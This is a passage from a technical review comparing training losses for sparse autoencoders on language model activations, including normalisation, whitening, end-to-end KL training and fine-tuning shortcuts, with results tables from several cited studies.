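Most language models rescale the activation to a standard size before each attention or MLP block, which is the argument for discarding length in the loss. If the rest of the model depended only on the direction of $x$, doubling the length of $x$ would halve the effect of a given error, and $G$ would be inversely proportional to the squared length of $x$, which is the weighting this loss uses. But each block adds its output to the unnormalised residual stream, where the same output turns a longer vector less.

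Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, exchanged either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. Exchanging directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as exchanging lengths, measured by KL divergence. The comparison probably understates how much length matters, since two random tokens can have similar lengths but very different directions.

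Their own SAEs also separate the effects of the loss and the encoder. They kept ordinary squared error but made the encoder's score for a feature depend mostly on the cosine between the activation and the feature's encoder direction. In Qwen3-8B, the variance explained stayed at 77%, while the accuracy of classifiers reading a single feature rose from 66.7% to 81.3%. When they instead reweighted the loss of a standard SAE so that tokens with activations of different lengths had equal gradients, they closed only 1.9–6.8% of that gap. Normalising the input, as Gao and colleagues did, removes length from both the encoder's input and the loss, and these results suggest that removing it from the encoder's input matters more.

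Ignoring activation length doesn't always help. The standard SAE detected sentiment better than the cosine encoder did, and in three models with a different kind of normalisation, the cosine encoder lost its advantage at deep layers.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested per-token normalisation with TopK SAEs by measuring the model's loss when reconstructions replaced the original activations. Centring and normalising each token's activation changed this loss by less than 0.02 in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, and raised it by 0.15 in Qwen-2.5-7B. By this measure, at least, the method is not a reliable improvement.

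### Errors of direction only

Cosine error also ignores the length of the reconstruction:

$$1 - \cos(x,\hat{x}) = 1 - \frac{x^\top \hat{x}}{\|x\|\,\|\hat{x}\|} = \frac12\left\|\frac{x}{\|x\|} - \frac{\hat{x}}{\|\hat{x}\|}\right\|^2$$

Cosine error is half the squared error between the activation and its reconstruction after each has been scaled to length one. A reconstruction half as long as the activation but pointing the same way has a cosine error of zero, so the measure does not penalize shrinkage of the whole vector.

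Discarding length suits applications that use only directions. *The Future is Sparse (2025)* trains an SAE on cosine error to compress the vectors that a recommender system searches by cosine similarity. In a language model, the reconstruction needs the missing length before it can replace the activation. Naihin and Stambler had a related problem: training collapsed when they removed all length information from the encoder but still required the decoder to output full-length activations.

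### Whitening

The methods so far leave the imbalance between directions largely in place. Whitening addresses it by giving each principal component its own scale. With $u_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ again standing for the components and their variances,

$$y_j = \frac{u_j^\top(x - \mu)}{\sqrt{\sigma_j^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by almost zero. Leaving $\varepsilon$ aside, every component of $y$ has variance 1, and the squared error becomes

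$$\|y - \hat{y}\|^2 = \sum_j \frac{(u_j^\top e)^2}{\sigma_j^2}$$

The average whitened error over tokens is $\sum_j r_j$, where $r_j$ is the unexplained share of variance along direction $j$. Ordinary FVU weights each $r_j$ by the variance along that direction, whereas whitened FVU is the plain average of the $r_j$ and so weights all directions equally, however much activations vary along them. This also solves the problem of units that Picozzi raised.

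In the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1, SAE A has a whitened error of $1/100 + 1/1 = 1.01$ and SAE B has $3/100 + 0 = 0.03$:

| | Squared error | Whitened error | KL divergence | KL divergence if the model ignores $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 2 | 1.01 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| SAE B | 3 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

B has both the lower whitened error and the lower KL divergence. The KL divergence is exactly half the whitened error because the sensitivities in the example (0.01 and 1) are the reciprocals of the variances. Whitening amounts to assuming that this reciprocal relationship always holds.

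Now suppose the later layers have zero sensitivity to $v$. Only the errors along $u$ matter, and the KL divergence is 0.005 for A and 0.015 for B. Ordinary squared error is also lower for A, but whitened error is still lower for B. Whitening removes the bias towards high-variance directions, but it uses only the statistics of the activations, which don't show which directions matter to the model. If sensitivity were uniform across principal components, as Salfati measured in GPT-2 for small amounts of noise, whitening would overweight the low-variance ones.

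None of the public suites mentioned here reports using whitening or cosine error. The *Gemma Scope* releases and *Llama Scope* rescale activations by a single constant, and OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4 SAEs use per-token normalisation. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes no rescaling, but its training recipe drops activations with extreme norms, which gives those tokens zero weight in the loss.

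### Whitened SAEs on SAEBench

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) ran the main test of whitening in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*. They trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with and without whitening, at two widths and several sparsity settings. This produced 12 pairs of ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and 8 pairs of TopK SAEs, each trained on 500 million tokens.

They scored the SAEs with *SAEBench*. Sparse probing measures how accurately a classifier can detect a concept from one feature. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether ablating a few features stops a classifier from relying on a confounding variable, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether ablating the features linked to one class reduces detection accuracy for that class alone.

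| | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |

Whitening improved sparse probing by about 5.5 percentage points for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. The gains in SCR and TPP were statistically significant only for ReLU SAEs, and the headline 372% improvement in TPP was from a very low base. Even after whitening, the ReLU SAEs scored below ordinary TopK SAEs on both SCR and TPP.

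Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that TopK benefits less because it keeps a fixed number of features and so discards weak but informative ones. Another possible explanation is that some of the ReLU gains come from a change in sparsity. Sarawatula and Klindt matched the ReLU pairs by $\lambda$, and the same $\lambda$ applied to strengths on a different scale need not produce the same L0. The TopK comparison avoids this problem because it fixes L0 directly, which makes the sparse probing result the most reliable of the three.

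The experiment also doesn't test whitened error as a loss. Sarawatula and Klindt whitened the encoder's input and applied the sparsity rule in whitened space, but they converted the reconstruction back before computing the loss, so training still minimised ordinary squared error. Whitening instead changed which features were kept. In raw units, a feature along $u$ in the example would typically have a strength of about 10 and one along $v$ about 1, so TopK would usually keep the feature along $u$. In whitened units both strengths are about 1, so TopK no longer favours the features that reduce the loss most, which may be why the variance explained fell.

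### Whether the lower fidelity is a real cost

A drop in variance explained is weak evidence that whitening harmed the SAE, because this metric weights directions by their variance, and whitening is meant to shift the SAE's capacity away from high-variance directions.

The model's own loss is a fairer measure, and it also got worse with whitening in Sarawatula and Klindt's experiment. The share of the loss not recovered rose from 1.0% to 3.2% for TopK and from 2.0% to 4.6% for ReLU, so the loss increase roughly tripled for TopK and doubled for ReLU, though they call the 2–3% drop in loss recovered modest. They suggest that whitening may use capacity on directions that contain only noise, and propose training on the model's loss instead.

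Delisle and Tan obtained a more favourable result with TopK SAEs that had 64 active features. They undid the whitening only after reconstruction, so their training loss was presumably the whitened error itself. The losses below are the model's loss with reconstructions in place, averaged over three seeds:

| | FVU, standard | FVU, whitened | Loss, standard | Loss, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
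| GPT-2 | 0.0043 | 0.0049 | 4.114 | 4.136 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0091 | 0.0095 | 3.196 | 3.202 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.0440 | 0.0491 | 3.042 | 3.041 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.00040 | 0.00096 | 2.505 | 2.465 |

FVU rose in all four models. The models' loss rose slightly in two, stayed level in one and fell in Qwen, where FVU more than doubled. A researcher going by FVU alone would have rejected the better SAE for Qwen.

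However, the Qwen result may be weak evidence about full whitening. Delisle and Tan set $\varepsilon$ to one ten-thousandth of the variance along PC1. In Qwen, PC1 accounts for about 99.9% of the variance, so no more than about a dozen other directions can have a variance above $\varepsilon$. The procedure divides the rest by nearly the same number, so they keep their relative sizes. It mainly shrinks PC1, and its benefit resembles that of removing PC1.

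### Comparing squared errors across scales

Squared errors on differently scaled activations are in different units, and some rescalings also change how much each token or direction counts. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page of scores for one *Gemma Scope* SAE, lists a squared error of 1.54 for activations with an average length of 149. This error appears to be averaged over the model's 2,304 dimensions, which would be consistent with the other scores on the page. If so, the same reconstructions have a total squared error per token of about 3,500, or about 0.16 on the scale used in training, where the average squared length is 1.

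FVU solves this problem when all activations are rescaled by a single constant. This is why *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* reports explained variance as its main score for activations that were centred but not rescaled. Scores are still comparable only if they use the same definition of explained variance. He et al. also use the term, but they divide the squared error by $\|x\|^2$ without subtracting the mean activation. Their formula would give about 84% for the SAE on Neuronpedia, whereas the page lists 75%.

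FVU scores computed after per-token normalisation or whitening are not comparable with scores on the original activations, because both operations change the weights inside the sums. Suppose one activation has length 100 and a squared error of 100, and another has length 1 and a squared error of 0.5. Together the errors are 1% of the total squared length, but 25.5% after each activation is scaled to length one. Whitening can even reverse the order of two SAEs. In the example, SAE A has a lower ordinary FVU than SAE B (2.0% against 3.0%) but a higher whitened FVU (50.5% against 1.5%).

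A fair comparison converts all reconstructions back to the original scale and scores them on the same tokens, as Delisle and Tan did. This puts the errors in the same units but restores the weighting by variance, so the comparison also needs to include the loss increase or KL divergence, which don't depend on the scaling of the activations.

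## Training on the model's output distribution

These rescalings all estimate the sensitivities in $G$ from the activations alone. End-to-end training doesn't need this estimate because it runs the rest of the model on the reconstructions and measures how much the model's predictions change. Braun and colleagues proposed the method for SAEs and tested it mainly on GPT-2 small.

### Three losses

They compared three losses, all with the same L1 penalty. The local loss is the standard one, $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \phi \sum_i f_i$, with the squared error measured at the SAE's own layer.

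The end-to-end loss replaces the squared error with the KL divergence between the model's original next-token distribution and the one it produces from the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{e2e} = \text{KL} + \phi \sum_i f_i$$

The third loss adds squared error at the layers after the SAE:

$$\mathcal{L}_{e2e+ds} = \text{KL} + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|_2^2 + \phi \sum_i f_i$$

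Here $l$ is the SAE's layer, $L$ is the number of layers, $a^{(k)}$ is the original activation at layer $k$, and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ is the activation there when the model runs on the reconstruction. The sparsity weight $\phi$ is a constant divided by the number of activation dimensions. SAEs trained on the three losses are called local, pure-KL and downstream SAEs below.

The downstream loss leaves out squared error at the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can drop parts of the activation that no later layer uses. The loss still pushes the later layers to compute what they normally would. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the squared error at later layers may again reward features of little functional importance.

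### One training step

A step of end-to-end training works on whole texts:

1. The original model processes a batch of texts, and the training program records the activations at the SAE's layer and the next-token distribution at every token.
2. The SAE computes a reconstruction of each activation, which takes the activation's place.
3. The later layers process the reconstructions with their weights frozen.
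4. The program computes the KL divergence between the new and original distributions. For the downstream loss, it also compares the activations at every later layer.
5. Backpropagation carries the gradient back through the frozen layers, and the optimiser updates only the SAE's weights.

The later layers have to stay frozen because the features are meant to explain the original model. If those layers could change, they could learn to compensate for bad reconstructions. Tamkin and colleagues trained a similar sparse codebook end to end in 2023, but they needed to train the model along with it to get adequate performance.

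Training on the output distribution changes the gradient that reaches the reconstruction. For squared error, this gradient is $-2e$, so training pushes equally hard against an error in any direction. For KL divergence, it is approximately $-Ge$ under the quadratic approximation, so an error produces no gradient along a direction with zero sensitivity and a large gradient along a very sensitive one. Because the loss covers the whole text, the gradient also accounts for effects across tokens that squared error misses.

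### Fewer active features for the same loss increase

Braun and colleagues trained each SAE on 400,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, or about 410 million tokens. Each SAE had 46,080 features, 60 times the width of GPT-2 small's residual stream. The runs below have similar loss increases within each layer. A feature counts as live if it activated at least once in 500,000 training tokens.

| Layer | SAE | L0 | Live features | Loss increase |
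|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | Pure KL | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | Downstream | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | Pure KL | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | Pure KL | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | Downstream | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

At layer 6, the local SAE needed about two and a half times as many active features per token as the pure-KL SAE, and nearly twice as many as the downstream SAE, which also had a lower loss increase. Braun and colleagues instead compared the SAEs at equal L0 for values from 50 to 300, and found that both end-to-end SAEs had less than 45% of the local SAE's loss increase.

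The advantage was smaller in some individual runs. At layer 10, a local SAE with an L0 of 74.9 raised the loss by 0.202. The pure-KL and downstream SAEs in the table, with slightly lower L0s, raised it by 0.131 and 0.144, or 65% and 71% as much.

The local SAEs still lagged behind when given two thirds more features or twice as many training texts. Neither change made a noticeable difference to their trade-off between L0 and loss increase. This supports the premise that squared error misallocates an SAE's capacity, at least for this model and SAE design.

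The number of live features is weaker evidence because it also depends on the learning rate. Braun and colleagues found that a higher learning rate reduced the number for all three losses, with little worsening of L0 or loss. At layer 6, the average gradient was about 27 times as large for the downstream SAE as for the local one, so some of the difference between 26,000 and 15,000 live features may come from the size of the training updates.

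### The cost of running the model

On a single A100 GPU, training took the following times:

| Layer | Local | Pure KL | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 h 45 min | 12 h 24 min | 12 h 30 min |
| 6 | 4 h 45 min | 11 h 20 min | 11 h 24 min |
| 10 | 5 h 19 min | 10 h 12 min | 10 h 20 min |

End-to-end training took about 3.3 times as long as local training at layer 2 and 1.9 times as long at layer 10, where fewer frozen layers follow the SAE. The squared errors at later layers add almost no training time because the model computes those activations anyway.

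These ratios can understate the compute end-to-end training needs when a lab trains many SAEs. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, notes that local training can stop the model at the SAE's layer and reuse the same activations for several SAEs. End-to-end training can do neither, and it can't shuffle activations from different texts. For six SAEs at a middle layer, Karvonen estimates that end-to-end training takes up to 48 times as much compute for the model's part of the work: a factor of four for the extra passes, two for running all the layers and six for repeating the work for each SAE.

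Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, make a similar complaint that SAE methods using the language model's gradients need many computationally intensive backward passes and still leave a significant increase in loss. Large releases still use squared error. For example, the standard transcoders described in the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* predict an MLP block's output from its input and are trained on the squared error of that prediction.

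### Reconstructions that are too short

End-to-end SAEs produce much shorter reconstructions than local ones. For the SAEs in the first table, the average ratio of the reconstruction's length to the activation's length, leaving out the first token, was:

| | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Pure KL | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Downstream | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

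Braun and colleagues attribute the shrinkage of the reconstructions to layer normalisation, which rescales activations before each block, so most of the difference in length doesn't affect the later layers. Reducing the feature strengths lowers the L1 penalty proportionally but often hardly changes the KL divergence, whereas squared error would penalise the shrinkage.

Shrinkage does some harm, because adding a block's output turns a shorter vector more. A perpendicular output of length 10 turns an activation of length 100 by about 6 degrees, but it turns a reconstruction of length 15 by about 34 degrees. This may be why the ratio is lowest at layer 10, where only a few blocks are left to add their outputs.

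Shrinkage makes FVU a poor score for these SAEs. A reconstruction with the right direction but 0.15 times the right length has a squared error equal to 72% of the activation's squared length. Shrinkage also complicates ablation. If the feature strengths are a third of the right size, subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the original activation may remove only about a third of what the feature represents. Ablating the feature inside the reconstruction would avoid this mismatch, but the result would then describe the model running on reconstructions.

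### The same predictions by a different path

Low KL divergence guarantees similar predictions, but the later layers could compute them differently. Braun and colleagues raise this objection to their own method. An SAE trained only on KL divergence might learn a feature that relies on a later-layer transformation that the original model doesn't use, or uses for something else. The feature would then help explain a computation that the model doesn't normally perform.

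To look for this, they compared the activations at every later layer with and without the SAE. The pure-KL SAE caused much larger squared errors than the local SAE at each of these layers, even though the two increased the loss by nearly the same amount. Downstream SAEs had a higher error than local SAEs at their own layer, but very similar errors at later layers.

Shrinkage explains only part of the gap. Normalising the activations before comparing them greatly improved the end-to-end SAEs' scores, but the overall pattern remained. Their reconstructions also matched the direction of the original activations less closely than the local SAE's did.

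Large errors in later layers may not change how the model computes its predictions, since the errors could lie along directions that those layers ignore. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a more direct check for transcoders that replace a model's MLP blocks. Researchers can replace all the blocks at once and give each transcoder either the original activations or activations that contain errors from earlier layers, or they can replace one block at a time. A transcoder that reproduces its block's computation exactly would score about the same in all three arrangements, while one that has learned to rely on a particular arrangement could fail in the others.

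### Features that change with the random seed

A second warning sign for pure-KL training appeared when Braun and colleagues retrained the SAEs with another random seed, which changed both the starting weights and the sample of texts. For each feature, they found the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any direction in the SAE trained with the other seed. Local and downstream SAEs learned similar features with both seeds. The pure-KL SAEs learned quite different features, although their L0 and loss increase were stable.

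The shape of $G$ suggests a benign explanation. If the output is insensitive to most directions in a given context, a decoder direction can contain arbitrary components that hardly affect the KL divergence. Two SAEs could then have features with the same meaning but different decoder directions.

Apollo Research, the organisation behind the paper, announced the results in a post, and a reader tested a version of this idea in the comments. The reader expected features from different seeds to be active on similar tokens even if their decoder directions differed, and checked this by computing the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. This similarity was also much lower for the pure-KL SAEs than for the others, so the two seeds' features differed in which tokens they were active on as well.

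The reader also found the cosine comparison flawed because its result depends on which SAE supplies the features and which supplies the matches. For example, if four local features surround one end-to-end feature, all four have a close match in the end-to-end SAE, but only one end-to-end feature has a close match in the local SAE. The reader still found the same overall pattern when comparing different types of SAE using a one-to-one matching of about 10,000 features.

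SAEs trained with squared error can also learn different features from different seeds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared 21 TopK SAEs per layer on GPT-2 and found both stable and unstable features, with stable ones more common in deeper layers. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on 5 million to 500 million tokens. Reconstruction often approached its final quality early, while agreement between features kept improving with more data.

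Undertraining could explain some of the disagreement between pure-KL runs. The pure-KL SAEs were still improving slightly when Braun and colleagues doubled the training set to 800,000 texts, while the downstream SAEs had stopped improving at 400,000. Nobody has shown that more data would make the pure-KL features agree. Until then, it is risky to treat a pure-KL feature from a single run as something the model contains.

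### Less feature splitting

Feature splitting should leave groups of features with similar decoder directions. Braun and colleagues measured this by finding each feature's nearest neighbour within the same SAE. The average cosine similarity to that neighbour was 0.166 higher in the local SAE than in the pure-KL SAE (95% confidence interval 0.163 to 0.168), and 0.04 higher than in the downstream SAE (0.037 to 0.043). The number of live features did not explain the difference.

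The larger figure may overstate how much pure-KL training reduces feature splitting. If decoder directions can contain components that the model ignores, random differences in those components would lower the similarity between features. Two features with the same useful direction would have a cosine similarity of only 0.5 if half of each one's squared length came from unrelated components. The downstream SAE has less freedom to include such components, and it differed much less from the local SAE.

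Braun and colleagues found examples of splitting in layer 6 by plotting the features of a local and a downstream SAE on a two-dimensional map and examining regions where one type was more common. In one region, each downstream feature was most active on "by" or "from" in a wide range of contexts, while the local SAE had separate features for phrases such as "goes by", "led by", "Posted by" and "killed by". Another region held 67 local features and only 3 downstream ones, all of which raised the probability of words that begin a new idea, such as "Moreover" and "Finally". One local feature did this in technical texts and another in baking recipes.

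The downstream SAE had 48 features in a region mostly devoted to the end-of-text token and line breaks, compared with 2 for the local SAE. In a region with many features for late positions in a text, it had 18, compared with 91 for the local SAE, though some of its positional features may have been elsewhere on the map. These examples suggest that the downstream SAE allocates its capacity differently, using less of it for fine distinctions between contexts. The researchers picked these regions by eye, so the examples don't show how common each difference is across the whole SAE.

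Most downstream features were fairly similar to local ones, but a second group pointed in very different directions. At layer 10, one region with 593 local features and 2 downstream ones was related to PC1 and the extreme activations at the first token.

### Whether the features are as easy to interpret

Braun and colleagues report that the gains came at no cost to interpretability. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an explanation of each feature from five passages where it was strongly active, and GPT-3.5 Turbo used the explanation to predict the feature's strength on other passages of this kind. They scored about 200 features per SAE and compared the averages. A positive difference means that the downstream SAE scored higher than the local one:

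| SAEs matched by | Layer | Difference in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
| L0 | 6 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.05 |
| L0 | 10 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.08 |
| Loss increase | 2 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Loss increase | 6 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.16 |
| Loss increase | 10 | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

With L0 matched, the experiment found no difference in score, but the intervals are wide enough to include a drop of up to 0.07 at layers 2 and 6. When the loss increase was matched instead, the downstream SAE scored clearly higher at those two layers, where it also had only about half as many active features per token. Since the advantage disappeared at equal L0, it probably came from sparsity and not directly from the loss. The table includes no pure-KL SAEs, so the claim that scores don't drop applies only to the downstream SAE.

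A more basic problem is what such scores measure. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model wrote explanations of 100 features per SAE, then used each explanation to judge whether the feature was actually active on the tokens marked in a passage.

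In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred. The trained models scored higher at the smallest sizes, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

Heap and colleagues found that the features in random and trained models differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In random models, features at every depth tended to be active on one or a few specific tokens, while in trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. A feature for a single word is easy to explain and predict, so it can score well even if it reflects nothing the model has learned. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average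 score is not evidence that SAEs have found what trained models have learned, not that SAEs miss it.

This weakens the claim of equal interpretability in two ways. Local and downstream SAEs could have the same average score while capturing different amounts of the model's learned computation. A general feature, such as one for "by", might also score higher than more specific ones, such as those for "led by" and "Posted by", because it is easier to describe. That would raise the downstream SAE's score for a reason largely unrelated to functional importance. Heap and colleagues tested neither effect on end-to-end SAEs, and they used a different scoring method.

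Reconstruction scores have a similar weakness. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) found that TopK SAEs explained about the same fraction of the variance in Pythia-70M before and after training. Much of the structure that allows a low squared error was therefore there before training, presumably because it comes from the distribution of tokens in the text. This fits Braun and colleagues' suspicion that ordinary SAEs may learn more about the dataset than about the network's computation.

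### Training on the measure used for scoring

Before end-to-end training was introduced, the loss increase was partly independent evidence of an SAE's quality, because SAEs were not trained directly to reduce it. Braun and colleagues trained SAEs on a closely related quantity, then used the loss increase to show that their SAEs were better. This raises the concern described by Goodhart's law, that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target.

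They reply that researchers trying to explain a network should prefer explanations that account for more of its performance. If so, keeping the loss increase small is part of the goal, and it makes sense to train on that increase or something close to it.

The reply is reasonable about predictions. The SAEs preserved GPT-2's predictions with fewer active features, on texts sampled separately from the training set. But an explanation should also describe how the model reaches its predictions, and a low loss increase is not enough to ensure that it does. The pure-KL SAE had a low loss increase, but it also had large errors in later layers and features that changed with the seed.

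The downstream loss addresses this problem by training on the squared error in later layers. Because the SAEs are trained to reduce that error, a low value is no longer independent evidence that the model follows its usual path. Stronger evidence for downstream SAEs comes from results that their loss did not target, such as agreement between seeds and the similarity of many features to those of local SAEs.

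The choice of loss also affects comparisons between interpretability methods. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* found that its method, which trains on the model's output distribution, gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders trained on squared error. Some of that advantage might have come from the loss, so the researchers also trained transcoders on KL divergence.

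### End-to-end SAEs on larger models

Karvonen trained TopK SAEs with about 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens for each. The end-to-end loss in these experiments combined KL divergence with squared error at the SAE's own layer, a term the downstream loss leaves out. In a separate fine-tuning test, KL divergence alone gave almost the same validation loss as the combination but a much higher squared error.

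The large efficiency gain seen with GPT-2 did not appear at every sparsity level. With 160 active features, squared error alone did as well as the end-to-end loss or slightly better. One reason may be that Braun and colleagues used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, which shrinks feature activations, while TopK SAEs have no such penalty. Karvonen suggests that KL training helps ReLU SAEs more because their reconstructions start out worse.

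A short period of KL training at the end of ordinary training matched full end-to-end training on the model's loss at most sparsity levels. But the end-to-end SAEs scored notably lower on several *SAEBench* tests, including TPP and SCR, the two tests based on ablating features, and feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases a general one should cover. The SAEs also scored lower on RAVEL, which tests whether changing the features for one attribute, such as a city's location, leaves related knowledge intact, such as the language spoken there.

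Two of those results are now weak evidence. Chanin (2026) examined the main *SAEBench* scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that researchers should not use TPP or SCR to evaluate SAEs. When the tests ablated 500 features, both scores fell as SAEs received more training. On artificial data with known features, SCR was negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality when the test ablated many features. The same criticism applies to the SCR and TPP gains that Sarawatula and Klindt reported for whitening.

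The RAVEL result is harder to dismiss because, in Chanin's audit, the RAVEL score for separating attributes varied by only 0.2% between runs on the same SAE and was one of the few scores that could distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin did not audit the absorption test.

Karvonen suspects that the lower scores came from the lack of shuffling, which left each batch with similar activations from the same text. But the squared-error SAEs were trained on the same texts in the same order, one at a time, so the lack of shuffling can explain the gap only if it harms end-to-end training more. In a fine-tuning test, increasing the batch from 2 texts to 32 made little difference. Karvonen also raises the possibility that the end-to-end features are more faithful to the model's computation but harder to interpret with current tests.

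Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tested KL training on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They divided web passages into segments of 16 tokens and trained SAEs on the activations in the middle segment. One version minimised the KL divergence of the predictions within that segment. Another minimised it in the next segment, which rewarded only information that affected later text.

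Both versions stopped becoming more interpretable after about 72 million training tokens. With more data, they also got worse at representing facts about the user, such as marital status, measured by the accuracy of the best single feature for each fact. Squared-error SAEs did not level off in the same way, and they benefited more from raising the number of active features from 16 to 50.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the KL loss may be too easy to minimise and so provide a weaker training signal than squared error. This would be consistent with the gradient $-Ge$, which is small wherever the remaining errors hardly affect the predictions. A fact about the user may matter only for occasional answers, and with 16-token segments the relevant prediction will often fall outside the text used for the loss. The experiment had no downstream term, so it did not test whether squared error at later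 layers would have kept these features.

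## Cheaper ways to make training depend on the model's computation

The short fine-tune that Karvonen tested avoids most of the compute that end-to-end training requires. The SAE trains on squared error as usual, and the loss includes the KL divergence at the model's output only for the last 25 million tokens, or 5% of the 500 million in the main experiments.

### A short fine-tune on KL divergence

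The fine-tuning loss changes how training measures the distance between an activation and its reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\Big(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\, D_{KL}\Big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{D_{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

Both quantities are averages over the batch, and the training program recalculates $\alpha$ for every batch. A scaling factor is necessary because the two losses differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations were normalised. Multiplying by $\alpha$ makes the two terms equal and the total as large as the squared error alone, so a sparsity penalty tuned for squared error keeps roughly the same relative weight. Backpropagation has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant. Otherwise $\alpha D_{KL}$ would equal the squared error again, and the KL divergence would have almost no influence on training.

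The quadratic approximation shows what the balancing does. For small errors, and leaving aside effects on other tokens, the gradient at the reconstruction is

$$-\Big(e + \frac{1}{\bar g}\,Ge\Big), \qquad \bar g = \frac{e^\top G e}{\|e\|^2}$$

where $\bar g$ is the average sensitivity along the current errors. Squared error alone gives $-2e$, a push of strength 2 in every direction. The combined loss gives a push of 1 along a direction the model ignores, 2 along one of average sensitivity, and 11 along one that is ten times as sensitive. Training therefore concentrates on the sensitive directions, but it never entirely stops correcting the others.

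Fine-tuning cut the loss increase by 20–50%. On Gemma 2 2B, with 40, 80 or 160 active features, it matched or beat training on the combined loss for all 500 million tokens and took about half as long. Karvonen estimates that the saving can exceed 90% with larger language models, or when several SAEs share the same stored activations. With only 20 active features, the fine-tuned SAE did worse than the end-to-end one and had not converged. It may have needed more tokens or a different learning rate.

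Karvonen says that Braun and colleagues train on both KL divergence and squared error throughout, but their basic loss has no squared error and their second version adds it only at later layers. Karvonen's end-to-end baseline is therefore a third method, in which the squared error penalizes the SAE for dropping parts of the activation that the model never uses. A short fine-tune can replace Karvonen's version of end-to-end training, but nobody has shown that it would find the same features as Braun and colleagues' method.

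### One simple error behind much of the gain

Karvonen also tried correcting the SAE's output without changing the SAE itself. One correction replaced $\hat{x}$ with $\hat{x} + UV\hat{x}$, where $U$ and $V$ are thin matrices, and another used a small neural network. Each achieved about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning the SAE. Adding either correction to an already fine-tuned SAE hardly improved the loss, which suggests that the corrections and fine-tuning fix mostly the same errors.

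The strongest clue comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W \leftarrow W + AB$$

The rank is the number of columns in $A$. Karvonen applied this to the weights of an SAE with about 65,000 features and found that a rank-2 adapter captured more than half the gain of full fine-tuning. This SAE's decoder has about 150 million weights, and a rank-2 update to it has only about 136,000.

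A rank-2 adapter changes each decoder direction $d_i$ to $d_i + a_i u_1 + b_i u_2$, with the same two vectors $u_1$ and $u_2$ for every feature. It can't correct tens of thousands of features independently, so the error it removes must be largely common to them. Karvonen does not identify that error. The results would fit reconstructions that were consistently too short along a few sensitive directions, because any of the fixes could lengthen the reconstructions.

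A smaller loss increase is therefore weaker evidence of better features. Braun and colleagues argued that squared error uses an SAE's capacity on the wrong features, but part of the harm to the model's predictions seems to come from a much simpler fault that can be fixed without new features. Full fine-tuning removed 20–50% of the original loss increase and left the other 50–80%. Fixing the simpler fault accounts for more than half of that reduction, or at least 10–25% of the original increase.

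### Mixed results on SAEBench

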